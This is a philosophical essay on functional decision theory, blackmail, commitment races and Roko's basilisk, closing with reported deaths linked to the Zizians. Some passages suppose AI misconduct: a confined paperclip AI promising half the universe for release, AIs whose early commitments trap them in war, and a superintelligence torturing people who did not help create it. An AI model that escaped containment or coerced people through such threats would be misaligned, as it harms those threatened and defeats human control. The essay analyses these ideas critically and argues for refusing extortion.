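Many philosophers think functional decision theory gives the wrong answer once a threat has arrived. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory's recommendations "insane". He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and someone who is extremely good at predicting people threatens to reveal it unless you pay $1, once. Nobody will threaten you like this again, so refusing would not discourage anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Someone who would refuse is less likely to be threatened, but you have already received the threat and can no longer avoid it.

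The example requires an extremely accurate predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a follower of functional decision theory would refuse to pay the $1 only if the threatener mistook fewer than one in a million refusers for people who would pay. But Schwarz can stipulate a predictor that accurate, and in that case Schwarz and the theory's followers do disagree about whether to pay.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) goes further with a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted that you would take the left box. Her error rate was one in a trillion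 trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

Functional decision theory implies that you should take the left box and burn. People whose decision procedure picks the left box almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should take the better one, and that any plausible decision theory must imply this.

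Abram Demski replied to MacAskill's critique that the description of the case implies that things could have gone differently, and that a policy should be judged by its results across all those possibilities. If a trillion trillion people faced the boxes, a policy of taking the left one would save nearly all of them $100 and burn about one of them to death. This is a coherent way to compare policies, but there are no other people in MacAskill's story, and even if there were, the person looking at the bomb would not benefit from the money they saved.

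Both sides can claim that their theory makes people better off. As Schwarz notes, among people who have received a threat, those who pay do far better. Among everyone who might have received one, those who would refuse can do better, because threateners mostly avoid them. Which theory does better also depends on what other agents are present, since a powerful agent might dislike followers of functional decision theory and punish them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what people do and not on which theory they use, but they admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

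As a compromise, MacAskill proposes asking separately what sort of person it is best to be and which act is best. It may be best to be someone who refuses threats, even though each refusal is a mistake.

This judgement is plausible, but it doesn't work as a plan, because a good predictor will treat someone who intends to refuse until the letter arrives and then pay as someone who pays. Only a person who is really prepared to take the loss can have the protection. So before any prediction, the two sides give much the same advice. They disagree about someone who already holds the letter. If that person cares only about what will happen from then on, the critics have the stronger case. The argument for refusing at that point relies on caring how the same policy would have turned out in situations that never arose. People can care about that, as they care about keeping a promise after it has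 stopped being useful, but nobody has shown that it is irrational not to.

### Whether the prediction depends on the decision

A threatener can predict accurately without examining anyone's reasoning, so accuracy alone doesn't make refusing worthwhile. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scottish people tend to choose one way and English people the other. A kidnapper who takes French hostages because France often pays ransoms is predicting in the same way. The prediction doesn't depend on the hostage's own resolve, so functional decision theory gives the hostage no more reason to refuse than causal decision theory does.

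It can also be unclear whether a predictor is examining the target's reasoning. MacAskill compares two calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. They are doing the same sums if the minus sign means "positive" in the country where people use the second calculator, and different sums if it means "negative" there. MacAskill concludes that there may be no fact about whether two machines, or a person and a predictor, are following the same procedure. That may be too pessimistic, since people agree that two ordinary calculators both add. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for finding out which events depend on a person's decision procedure, and without one nobody can apply their theory to a hard case.

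Counting every use of a procedure can also give odd results when no one is making a threat. In Schwarz's example, a person knows that having children would make them miserable, and has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the procedure they share with their father had led to not having children, they would probably not exist. Since they would rather exist miserably than not exist, the theory implies that they should have children.

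Schwarz also thinks people can get the benefits of refusing without a new decision theory. Suppose Donald has a secret and is so proud that he would rather see himself and his threatener exposed than pay her. He then prefers to refuse, even if he considers only the effects of refusing, and anyone who knows him will see no point in threatening him.

A moral objection to complying can have the same effect as pride. Someone who would rather suffer than help build a torturer will refuse under causal decision theory too. If predictors can recognise such people, they have as little to gain from threatening them as from threatening Donald. This kind of refusal also survives Schwarz's objection, because the person's reason not to help doesn't depend on preventing the threat and so still applies if the threat is made anyway.

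### When the threatener commits first

In all these cases, the threatener makes the threat only if she predicts that the target will give in. She could instead commit to threatening everyone and punishing everyone who refuses, whatever she predicts. Refusing would then not prevent the threat, and a target who knows about her commitment would have no self-interested reason to refuse under either decision theory.

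For someone choosing a policy in advance, stubborn threateners like this have the same effect as prediction errors. Suppose a target will meet one threatener, who has a 1 in 500 chance of being stubborn and otherwise predicts perfectly. With the sums from mechanical blackmail, refusing costs $2,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so a self-interested target should pay.

Stubbornness is risky for the threatener, though. She gains $1,000 from each target who pays and loses $1,000,000 on each who refuses, so she profits only if fewer than about one in a thousand refuse. If there are enough stubborn threateners, it makes sense for targets to pay. But if even a few targets in a thousand are certain to refuse, no threatener gains by committing to be stubborn. Each side would like to commit before the other does.

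In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that this could end in disaster. He is concerned with agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Two such agents might play Chicken, in which drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If both throw away theirs at the same time, they crash.

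Kokotajlo notes that an agent can commit "first" by committing before it learns of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. An agent that can work out what others have committed to may lose by doing so, because it will then adapt to them. It therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought very much, when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet many years later, each finds the other's demands unfair, and their commitments lock them into war.

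This is also a problem for the argument that one should refuse as a matter of policy. A policy chosen in advance can only be as good as the beliefs behind it. Someone who never revises it may be committed to a disaster, but someone who revises it whenever they learn about a new threatener can be manipulated by threateners who influence what they learn. No way of deciding what to learn from seems to work well against every possible opponent. Greater intelligence might not help either, because the opponents could be more intelligent too, just as getting better at Go does not help a player beat an exact copy of themselves.

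Yudkowsky is more optimistic. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. Suppose he and another player can share $10 if they agree on a split, and the other player insists on $6. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would agree with probability slightly less than 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5, no matter how early they committed to demanding $6. Yudkowsky has acknowledged, however, that he can't derive this response from first principles, and two players with different ideas of fairness would still sometimes end up with nothing.

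### Giving in some of the time

The target of a threat can use the same method. It sometimes gives in, but with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better without the threat.

Take a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100. If one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. A fair arrangement would be to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. Now suppose that one driver commits to going straight, and the other responds by swerving 97% of the time. The committed driver's average result is

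0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 that the coin toss would have given. The limit is about 97.1%, and a driver who swerved more often than that would make the commitment worthwhile.

Against an opponent who really won't swerve, the second driver loses 3.97 on average by following this rule, compared with 100 by never swerving. Always swerving would reduce the loss to 1, but it would encourage every other driver to commit to not swerving.

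The rule works even better in mechanical blackmail. If the target pays 99.9% of the time, the threatener gains an average of $999 from payments and loses an average of $1,000 from exposure, so the threat is no longer profitable. A target who receives a threat anyway loses $1,999 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 lost by always refusing. This policy beats always paying if the threatener mistakenly threatens fewer than about half of the people who follow it, whereas always refusing does so only if the error rate is below 0.1%.

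The target can afford to be this lenient only because the threatener has so much to lose. Let g be what she gains if the target complies and k what it costs her to make the threat and carry it out after a refusal. The threat is unprofitable if the target complies with a probability below

k/(g + k).

In the mechanical case, k is a thousand times g and the limit is about 99.9%. If k is only a tenth of g, the limit falls to about 9%. If she loses nothing by carrying out the threat, any chance of compliance makes it worth making, so the target has to refuse every time. The basilisk would be close to this last case, because it would gain its own existence from people's help and would presumably lose very little in comparison by torturing one of them.

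The threatener must also be unable to foresee the random choice. If she can predict how the target's dice will land, she will make her threat when the roll will require the target to comply. And if the roll requires refusal, the target still has to refuse, even though paying would now be much better for them. Schwarz's objection to refusing after receiving the letter applies equally to refusing because of the dice.

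### When giving in would hurt other people

In Chicken and mechanical blackmail, the target can give in without hurting anyone else. A rule of sometimes giving in is harder to accept when the target's choice would hurt other people.

If kidnappers lose enough when a kidnapping fails, families could make the crime unprofitable by paying most ransoms and refusing the rest at random. Most kidnapped children would come home, but some parents would have to let their child die when they could have paid, because refusing might prevent other kidnappings. Hardly any parents would do this, and kidnappers would know it. A law that blocked some payments at random might be more believable, though it would be hard to defend to the families it affected.

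In the basilisk case, giving in hurts other people. If helping is wrong because it endangers them, leaving the decision to dice does not make it right. A soldier who rolled dice to decide whether to shoot prisoners would be no less guilty when he shot them. In the earlier example with a billion refusers, complying added ten expected victims and spared the target a 0.1% risk of torture. Complying with a probability of 97% would add 9.7 expected victims. Complying with a probability of 1% would add 0.1, which is still 10,000 times the resulting reduction in the target's own risk. On those numbers, every reduction in the probability of complying is an improvement, so the best probability is zero.

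The rule also assumes that there is a fair bargain between two parties. Two drivers have equal claims to the road, and two people dividing $10 can reasonably expect half each. The basilisk has no claim to anyone's help in return for not torturing them, so its fair share is whatever people would have given it without the threat. Its other victims have no say in the bargain. A target who sometimes complied would be reducing their own risk by endangering the other victims, even though refusing every time would give the basilisk even less reason to make the threat.

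## Whether refusal removes a threat that is never delivered

In mechanical blackmail, the threatener predicts the target's response and then sends a letter. In the basilisk case, the target acts first. People alive today decide whether to help, and the agent, if it ever exists, decides later whether to punish them. By then it can look up who helped. The people have to predict what the agent will do without having received a letter from it.

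The example of Alice and Bob shows how this could still work as a threat. Nothing Bob does can cause Alice to pay, but she has read his program and knows how it will treat her. If Bob follows functional decision theory, he will reason that Alice has already worked through the same program, so she must have reached the same conclusion he now reaches about punishing her. He therefore treats his decision as determining both what happens to her and what she expected. She will have paid if he is the sort of agent that punishes, and not otherwise.

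### What the threat depends on

For a real person to be in Alice's position, all of these must be true:

1. The agent will exist, and help from people like the target makes that likelier or brings it forward.
2. The agent treats what people expected of it as depending on its own later choice.
3. The target understands the agent well enough that the target's expectation really does depend on what the agent would do.
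4. The agent can tell that the target understood it this well.
5. The target would help if they expected punishment, but not otherwise.

The agent may not reason in this way about people who lived before it. In the 2026 LessWrong debate, one participant pointed out that an agent that starts out following causal decision theory has a reason to turn itself into one that carries out its threats, because others will then believe them. But this reason covers only people who form their expectations after the change, since the agent can't cause a dead person to have expected anything. The basilisk's defender replied that the agent might have learned another decision theory before it became powerful, or might care how many possible worlds contain it. Either could be true, but an agent could be extremely intelligent without either being true.

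Another participant argued that any one person is only one of perhaps 10^100 possible minds, so the agent would have no reason to think about that person in particular. The defender answered that the agent would come from the same planet as the person. That seems right, since the agent could learn about the person by searching old emails and forum posts. But the threat can't work unless the person also knows about the agent, and the person has no comparable records of it.

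### Why punishing a refuser gains nothing

As before, g is what the agent gains from one person's help and k is what it costs the agent to punish one person. Let a be the chance that the target helps if the agent is one that punishes refusers, and b the chance that the target helps if it is not. Punishing is worthwhile for the agent only if

(a − b) × g > (1 − a) × k.

The left side is the value of the extra help the agent gets by being a punisher. The right side is the agent's average loss from punishing a target who refuses anyway.

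For someone who would refuse no matter what the agent was like, a and b are both zero. The left side is then zero and the right side is k, so punishing this person would be a pure loss for the agent. It doesn't matter how much the agent wants to exist, because the formula multiplies g by zero. Nor does it matter how terrible the torture would be, unless the thought of it changes the person's mind.

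Refusing protects people only if they would still refuse after learning that the agent was serious. Someone who refuses because they think the agent is bluffing would help if they believed the threat, so for them a is higher than b, and the agent has something to gain by not bluffing.

If such a person could read the agent's mind perfectly, two outcomes would be stable. In one, the agent would punish refusers, so the person foresees this, helps, and is not punished. In the other, the agent wouldn't punish anyone, so the person foresees this and keeps their money. The April 2026 post defending compliance also says that "yes" and "no" could each be self-confirming, and it takes the number of people who are deeply disturbed by the basilisk as a sign that the answer is "yes", but people can be disturbed without helping. The agent doesn't torture anyone in either outcome. It would do so only if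 somebody had made a mistake, or if it stuck to its policy after the policy had failed.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky already suggested in his angry 2010 reply to Roko that refusing removes the motive. He thought there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal extortion, but admitted that nobody had formally proved this yet. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion said you can tell trade from extortion because you are better off if others expect you to keep your side of a trade, but worse off if they expect you to give in to extortion.

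In the same reply, Yudkowsky told people not to think about distant extortionists in much detail, because only detailed thinking could give such an extortionist a motive to carry out its threat. He wanted to leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly AI. He also suggested that such an AI could cancel out the effects of any real extortion, so that no agent would profit from it.

He explained himself more calmly in a 2014 statement, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes in full. He wrote that the most obvious obstacle is that an agent that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did in the past. He did not think this objection was decisive, because it relies on causal decision theory. Anyone who rejects that theory's answer to the prisoner's dilemma, as he does, may have to give up the objection too.

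Yudkowsky's next point doesn't depend on causal decision theory. The agent would do best if people helped it because they wrongly believed it would punish them otherwise, since it would then get their help without using resources on torture. So a target has a reason to fear the agent only if they can tell an agent that would really punish them from one that would just let them think so. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to tell the two apart, even if they tried. Two AIs that understood each other deeply and badly wanted to cooperate might be able to, but a human target has no reason to try, since succeeding would only give the agent a motive to hurt them.

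Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, has made the same argument about promises. Suppose people have locked up an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and it offers them half the universe if they let it out. They can't follow its reasoning, but they guess it has a 50% chance of keeping its word, which seems better than their other prospects. Soares thinks they will get nothing, because they would have made the same guess about an AI that planned to cheat them. Keeping the promise would therefore make the AI no more likely to be released, and it would lose half the paperclips.

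A person who helps the basilisk out of vague fear is making a similar guess. They would have felt the same fear if the agent had been harmless, so a and b are equal, and the agent has no more reason to punish them than to punish someone who always refuses.

Raemon adds that people in this position should stop thinking about the subject. If thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, they shouldn't do it, and if it isn't, worrying is a waste of time. The argument overlooks that more thought might turn up a useful precaution. But the only precaution anyone has proposed is to help the agent, and someone who has already rejected that on moral grounds has little left to find out.

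Yudkowsky said he had further objections but would not publish them, in case somebody found a way around them. According to the 2026 post, he may have said this only to reassure people. Since nobody can examine these objections, they shouldn't count for either side.

### Whether a rough idea of the agent is enough

The 2026 post's main reply is that people don't need to know much about the agent. Most of a superintelligence's mind is irrelevant to whether it would torture a human. The reasoning behind the threat is short, so anyone who has followed it already understands the relevant part of the agent's mind.

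A rough model of an agent is often enough to predict what it will do, but it is less reliable when the agent gains from others guessing wrong. A passenger who knows nothing about a ship's captain can predict that the captain will steer around a reef. It is much harder to predict whether a poker player who keeps raising has a good hand. The basilisk is more like the poker player. A short argument may show that it would want people to expect punishment, but every agent that wants help would want that, including those that would never punish anyone.

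The post nearly concedes this. It considers an agent that works through the human's argument in an isolated part of its mind, concludes that it should torture people, and then ignores that conclusion. The post replies that if the agent could rationally ignore it, the human must have been wrong to think the argument sound. That is true, but it gives the human no way to know whether the argument is sound.

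The defender also compared the basilisk to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave behind an open one containing $1,000. If the predictor is usually right, people who leave the $1,000 tend to get the $1 million. In the defender's comparison, the frightened human is the predictor and the basilisk is the person choosing. Like leaving the $1,000, torturing refusers is a small sacrifice that benefits the basilisk if the human foresaw it and helped build the basilisk as a result.

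The comparison shows that the threat might work even if the human predicts the agent's conduct poorly. With these sums, leaving the $1,000 is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Similarly, if one person's help is worth a thousand times what the agent loses by punishing them, the agent gains by being a punisher even if this raises the chance of help only from 1% to 1.1%. So the agent lacks this reason to punish only if the human's expectation doesn't depend on the agent's real conduct, or depends on it so slightly that the agent can ignore the difference. Humans could understand superintelligences badly without meeting that condition.

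Soares thinks an AI could push the chance that a human's decision had really depended on the AI's own decision below one in a trillion trillion. That confidence takes about as much evidence as correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row. A superintelligence that could study a person's writings, or a scan of their brain, might see that they had never looked at anything that could distinguish an AI that would carry out its threat from one that was bluffing.

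I think this answer is probably right about particular people, whose ideas of the basilisk come from a few posts and their own anxiety. But humans sometimes discover the truth by abstract reasoning. If punishing were the best policy for such an agent, philosophers might be slightly more likely to conclude that it was, and slightly more people might be frightened into helping. The link would be extremely weak, but nobody has shown that it is zero, and Soares offers his figure only as a guess.

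### Punishing everyone as a policy

An agent can treat whole classes of similar people alike instead of deciding about each person separately. The 2026 post considers this case and argues that nobody can escape by declaring themselves an exception. Punishing every refuser then benefits the agent if the share of the class who would help because of the threat is above k/(g + k), which is the same threshold as for a single target who gives in some of the time.

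If one person's help is again worth a thousand times what the agent gives up to punish someone, the agent benefits from the policy as soon as about one person in a thousand would give in, and the other 999 would have gained nothing by refusing.

The agent could do better by sparing the people it recognises as firm refusers. It would receive just as much help and save the resources that nearly all the punishments would use.

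But the agent might still punish people who firmly refuse, as a prosecutor might make an example of a stubborn defendant, so that nobody else has anything to gain by becoming firm. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about AIs in general in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Some AIs may choose their policies as if they had not yet learned anything about their situation. This helps them avoid foolish commitments, but each side still has an incentive to make its own decisions depend less on the other side's. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid disastrous conflicts in most cases, but doesn't think this argument shows that they will.

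Refusing therefore can't remove a threat from an agent that would carry it out even if everybody refused. Soares discusses the reverse case, in which humans try to extort a superintelligence by threatening to run a huge number of copies of it and make them miserable unless it gives up half the universe. He thinks it should ignore them even if they are mad enough to do it, because otherwise others would make themselves equally mad to exploit it. But he allows that giving in could make sense if it would encourage nobody else. Someone who expects to face only one basilisk could argue that this exception applies to them.

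The better reply is that people today cannot tell which policy the agent has. An agent that spares firm refusers, one that punishes everyone and one that only bluffs would all look the same to them. Someone who defends the threat by saying that a rough model is enough can't also assume that people know this detail of the agent's policy. If they don't know it, the harshest policy won't make them help more, so the agent gains nothing by choosing it. This makes indiscriminate punishment unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an agent that is committed to it for no good reason.

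The post also suggests that the agent could save resources by torturing people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the possible worlds in which it exists. But this would weaken the threat, because if the agent carried it out in only one world in a thousand, each refuser's risk would fall by a factor of a thousand.

In an older LessWrong discussion, someone asked why an agent that was sure to exist would use threats when it could promise to reward its helpers. Threats take few resources when most people comply, because the agent has to punish only those who refuse, while rewards take few resources when few people help. If 1% of people would help in either case, an agent that uses threats has to punish 99 people for each helper, and one that uses rewards has to reward only that helper. Widespread refusal therefore gives the agent a reason to switch to rewards, unless each reward takes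 far more resources than a punishment. The agent could also reward people who help and punish those who refuse.

### People who are already frightened

The defender's most personal worry was that it might be too late to refuse. Someone who had never thought about the basilisk could perhaps have decided in advance to ignore it, but someone who has studied it for months may feel that the threat already applies to them and that no decision they make now will change that.

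The basilisk's incentive depends on whether the threat would get help out of the person, not on how long they have thought about it or how frightened they are. Someone who lies awake every night and still doesn't help is a refuser. One participant in the debate said that if the basilisk reasons correctly about a person, that person's acts determine what it concludes. The researcher in retro blackmail has only an old copy of the system's code, but the basilisk would exist later and have the whole record of the person's life, including a refusal they decided on yesterday.

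A copy's compliance would gain the agent nothing, because the agent needed help from the original, who didn't give any. This answers a defender who objects that the agent might copy the person as they were at their most frightened and find that the copy gives in.

None of this helps a person who will give in. Another participant told the defender that people can choose whether acausal extortion works, and the defender asked whether everyone always has that choice. Some people may not, because they are too frightened to refuse, and the threat then works on them. But they usually can't know this beforehand, and the argument that they are already caught makes them more likely to give in.

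Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that Roko had to show either that reason requires people to give in or that some known human weakness makes giving in inevitable, and that he showed neither. People give in to some ordinary threats and resist others, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't resist a threat that nobody has made.

### Norms among distant minds

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about when agents can cooperate by reasoning about each other, offers a different kind of reassurance. He thinks agents would do better to look for what a great many minds would accept than to bargain with one. In his view, working out short arguments about what other minds would agree to is also more efficient than simulating them, as two civilisations usually do to strike a bargain in stories about acausal trade. He expects the result to be a kind of society with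 shared norms, which he calls "acausal normalcy", and he compares the search for these norms to moral philosophy.

He thinks respect for boundaries is probably among them. A boundary can be a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, and respecting it means not crossing it without the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. A norm like this would presumably forbid torturing people to get them to help build something. Civilisations could support it by refusing to trade with those that broke it.

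The 2026 post considers this one of the most important objections to the basilisk, but replies that the norms might cover only minds intelligent enough to help make them. People have norms against killing and eating one another, but they kill and eat animals in enormous numbers, partly because animals can't argue back. A superintelligence might see humans the same way. One answer is that it could not be sure that nothing greater existed, and might want a norm that would protect it if something did. But people could have reasoned the same way about animals, and most have not stopped eating them.

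The agent's power raises a similar doubt. A commenter on Critch's essay argued that an agent would have little interest in cooperating with anyone if it knew that nothing could rival it. An agent unsure how its power compares with that of others might be more careful, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel out its advantage exactly.

Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms, and he doesn't claim that the norms would protect people from AI. Raemon, who recommends the idea to anxious readers as a better thing to think about, compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not. The child is better off there than alone with one hostile adult, but isn't guaranteed to be safe. Acausal normalcy gives some reason to think that extortion would be unusual among advanced minds, but the case for refusing shouldn't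 rely on it.

The argument from human ignorance could also stop applying. One commenter on Raemon's post agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that once advanced AIs exist, one acting for humanity might understand distant extortionists well enough to become a real target. Ignorance would no longer protect it, so a firm policy of refusing would matter much more.

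### How willingness to comply endangers other people

If an agent adopts a policy of extortion only because enough people would give in, those people endanger everyone who would refuse. They give the agent a reason to torture people once it exists, which is a different harm from giving it the means to exist, the concern in the argument about complicity. An agent built entirely by volunteers who were never afraid would not have this reason.

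This harm also differs from that of paying a ransom, which encourages later threats. Giving in to the basilisk strengthens a threat that people already face.

One person's willingness to give in can influence the agent's policy enough to matter, even when many others have heard of the threat. Suppose a million people have heard of it, and the agent will punish refusers if more than 1,000 of them would give in. Suppose nobody knows how many would, and any number up to 10,000 seems equally likely. The chance that one particular person's willingness brings the total above 1,000 is then about 1 in 10,000. If it does, the agent will punish about 999,000 people. On average, that person's willingness adds about 100 victims if the agent is certain to exist, and 10 if it has a 10% chance of existing.

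A larger population would make little difference. If ten times as many people had heard of the threat and the other numbers rose in proportion, each person would be a tenth as likely to decide the outcome, but ten times as many people would suffer if that person did.

The result depends on not knowing which side of the threshold the numbers will fall on. If fewer than 100 people in the world would ever give in, or if 50,000 certainly would, one more makes almost no difference. A follower of functional decision theory might say that a person's conclusion also determines what everyone who reasons the same way will do, and that this could be enough people to cross the threshold. But nobody can reliably tell who those people are. When the numbers are far from the threshold, the objection to complying has to rest on the effects of the help itself, or on Parfit's idea that people can act wrongly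 by joining a group that together does harm.

A more serious difficulty is that the two most popular answers to the basilisk don't fit together perfectly. One is that humans know too little for the threat to work, and the other is that refusing removes the incentive to punish. If Yudkowsky is right that no human understands the agent well enough for its threat to work, then willingness to comply gives the agent no reason to punish anyone. In that case, refusing removes no incentive, and people who give in don't endanger others by creating one.

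People who help the basilisk out of fear can't defend themselves by saying that their readiness to help gives it no reason to torture anyone. They are afraid because they believe the agent will torture refusers to get help, and if that is true, their own readiness to help is part of the reason. If they are wrong, they are still like a man who shoots at a stranger with a gun he wrongly thinks is loaded, because he was willing to hurt someone even though he didn't.

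### Refusing because it works and refusing anyway

Suppose Ruth refuses to help the basilisk because she has concluded that refusing removes its motive. Sam refuses because helping would endanger other people, and he would refuse even if he were sure the basilisk would punish him. They behave the same way as long as nothing changes.

Ruth's refusal depends on a complicated argument, so she may start to help if a clever defence of indiscriminate punishment convinces her. The agent can therefore gain from being the kind that punishes everyone, provided Ruth can find out that it is. She could try to adopt refusal as a fixed policy, but functional decision theory itself recommends complying when the punishment is bad enough and the agent makes enough mistakes. Sam's refusal doesn't depend on what the agent would do. Learning that it would carry out its threat would frighten him without changing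 his decision, so the agent gains nothing from him by being willing to do so.

So the person who isn't trying to influence the agent is harder to extort. Parfit describes a similar case. You and I are alone on a desert island, neither of us can deceive the other, and each of us normally does whatever is best for himself. You turn yourself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and you have a bomb that could destroy the island. By threatening to set it off, you make me your slave. I can escape by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who always ignores threats. Once you can see that I have changed, you will stop threatening me, because carrying out the threat would kill you too.

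Parfit thinks it would be rational for me to become someone who ignores threats, but not that it would then be rational for me to ignore one. He imagines that you forget for a moment that I have changed, and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and we both die. Parfit calls me "rationally irrational", because I had good reason to become a person who would act so stupidly. My refusal is a disaster for me and is "better for no one".

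This criticism doesn't apply to Sam's refusal. If the agent is stubborn and punishes him, that is terrible for him, but his refusal was still better for the people his help would have endangered. Ruth is in a worse position because she refuses in order to prevent the threat, and her refusal may not do that.

People could not gain Sam's immunity by adopting his principle only for the sake of safety. They would have a reason to abandon it as soon as it stopped keeping them safe, which would make them like Ruth. Sam is immune as a by-product of caring about something else. Parfit sees the same problem with any belief that people adopt because it is useful. He says that they would need something like a hypnotist to give them the belief and make them forget why they had wanted it.

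People who already think helping would be wrong may feel calmer knowing that an agent would have little to gain by threatening them, and calm people find it easier to do what they think is right. They can also strengthen their conviction for its own sake, for instance by thinking about the people the agent would hurt instead of the harm they might face themselves.

Being hard to extort is not a virtue in itself. In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that he no longer responds to threats. Someone who cared about nobody would likewise not respond to threats against other people. Sam refuses because he cares what happens to other people, so an agent could threaten to hurt them instead of him. He would be foolish to stop caring about them in order to be harder to extort.

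## What refusing requires of a person

Sam, who refuses to help the basilisk because helping would endanger other people, might wonder whether refusing is enough. He could also work lawfully to prevent the basilisk from being built, for instance by supporting regulation or research on safer AI, or he could retaliate against the people he sees as threats. The arguments for refusing may also support prevention, but they don't support retaliation.

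### From withholding to preventing

If only the number of victims matters, opposing the project looks as important as refusing to help it. In the earlier example, the agent would torture 1% of a billion refusers, which is 10 million people. One person's help raised its chance of existing by one in a million, which added ten victims on average. If the same effort spent opposing the project lowered that chance by the same amount, it would spare ten people on average.

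Most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to protect them. Preventing the basilisk also demands more of a person than refusing to help build it. Sam can withhold his help from any number of projects at once, but he can campaign against only a few, and campaigning takes time he could give to other good causes. He also has to know what to oppose, and while he may have some idea of what makes AI dangerous in general, nobody can say which laboratory will build the basilisk. Opposition can even backfire, as Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the subject did. So prevention is one worthwhile cause among others, and how much of it a person owes depends on what they could achieve.

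In the benevolent version, stopping the agent would also prevent the good it would do. Changing the design so that the agent punished nobody would be better, and Roko asked for this in 2010.

The basilisk might punish people who campaign against it more harshly than people who only refuse to help build it. That gives Sam a selfish reason not to campaign, but if fear made him give up a campaign he believed in, he would be giving in to a smaller version of the same demand.

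### Why retaliation is different

The main moral argument for refusing is that people may not expose others to grave harm to spare themselves. Someone who accepts this argument can hardly justify shooting an engineer. Martyrdom doesn't justify retaliation either, since martyrs accept suffering themselves rather than inflicting it on others.

Decision theory doesn't recommend retaliation here either. In mechanical blackmail, the target who refuses keeps his $1,000 and does nothing else, and a threatener who foresees this already expects to gain nothing. Retaliation would make a failed threat worse for her, which might deter a few threateners who predict badly. It would matter most for a target who sometimes gives in, because the worse a failed threat is for her, the more often he can give in without making threats profitable. But retaliation has to hurt the threatener to have these effects,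 and the basilisk doesn't exist. The engineers who work on AI today have not threatened to torture anyone for withholding help.

Believing in the threat does not justify killing engineers to prevent the agent from being built, even if the believer thinks this might save more people than it killed. That reasoning multiplies a tiny, invented probability by an enormous harm, as Pascal's mugger does, and could justify killing almost anybody. The engineer would certainly die, but colleagues would probably carry on the work, and the violence would discredit everyone who opposed the project lawfully. Self-defence in law also usually requires an imminent attack, and an agent that may not arrive for decades, if ever, does not meet that requirement or the similar one for duress. Hobbes would not excuse people who broke the law because of a private vision, and a belief that nobody else can check is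 an even worse reason to kill.

Retaliators also have to decide what counts as a threat. Kokotajlo's two AIs both resolved to punish bullies, and they ended up at war because they defined bullying differently. Someone who believes in fighting back against extortion, and regards every tax bill and parking fine as extortion, will get into many conflicts.

### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a blogger with a degree in computer engineering, was an avid reader of LessWrong. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk. In a blog post it quoted, she said she had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would have her "tortured until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's agent punished people for giving too little help, whereas the AIs LaSota described would punish people for obstructing them.

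Outsiders call LaSota and her associates the Zizians. Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult (WTOP News, *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group*, 2026). The group's outlook combined veganism, anarchism and a theory that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. Its members also took timeless decision theory to require resolute opposition to whatever they judged wrong, including blackmail. Mojave, a critic of the group, treats functional decision theory and Roko's basilisk as two of the four parts of its philosophy in *The Zizians*.

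Neither theory requires that kind of resistance. Functional decision theory sometimes recommends paying, and it doesn't specify which social norms are wrong or whom to fight.

Authorities have linked people in the group to six deaths. The first was in Vallejo, California, in November 2022. Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old landlord, had sued members of the group for unpaid rent. By his own account, several people attacked him and left him with about 50 stab wounds. The attack blinded him in one eye. Lind shot two of the people involved, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that their attack had provoked the shooting. Their trial is due to start in January 2027. In January 2025, somebody stabbed Lind to death outside his property. Prosecutors have charged a 22-year-old data scientist with his murder and allege that the motive was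 to stop Lind from testifying.

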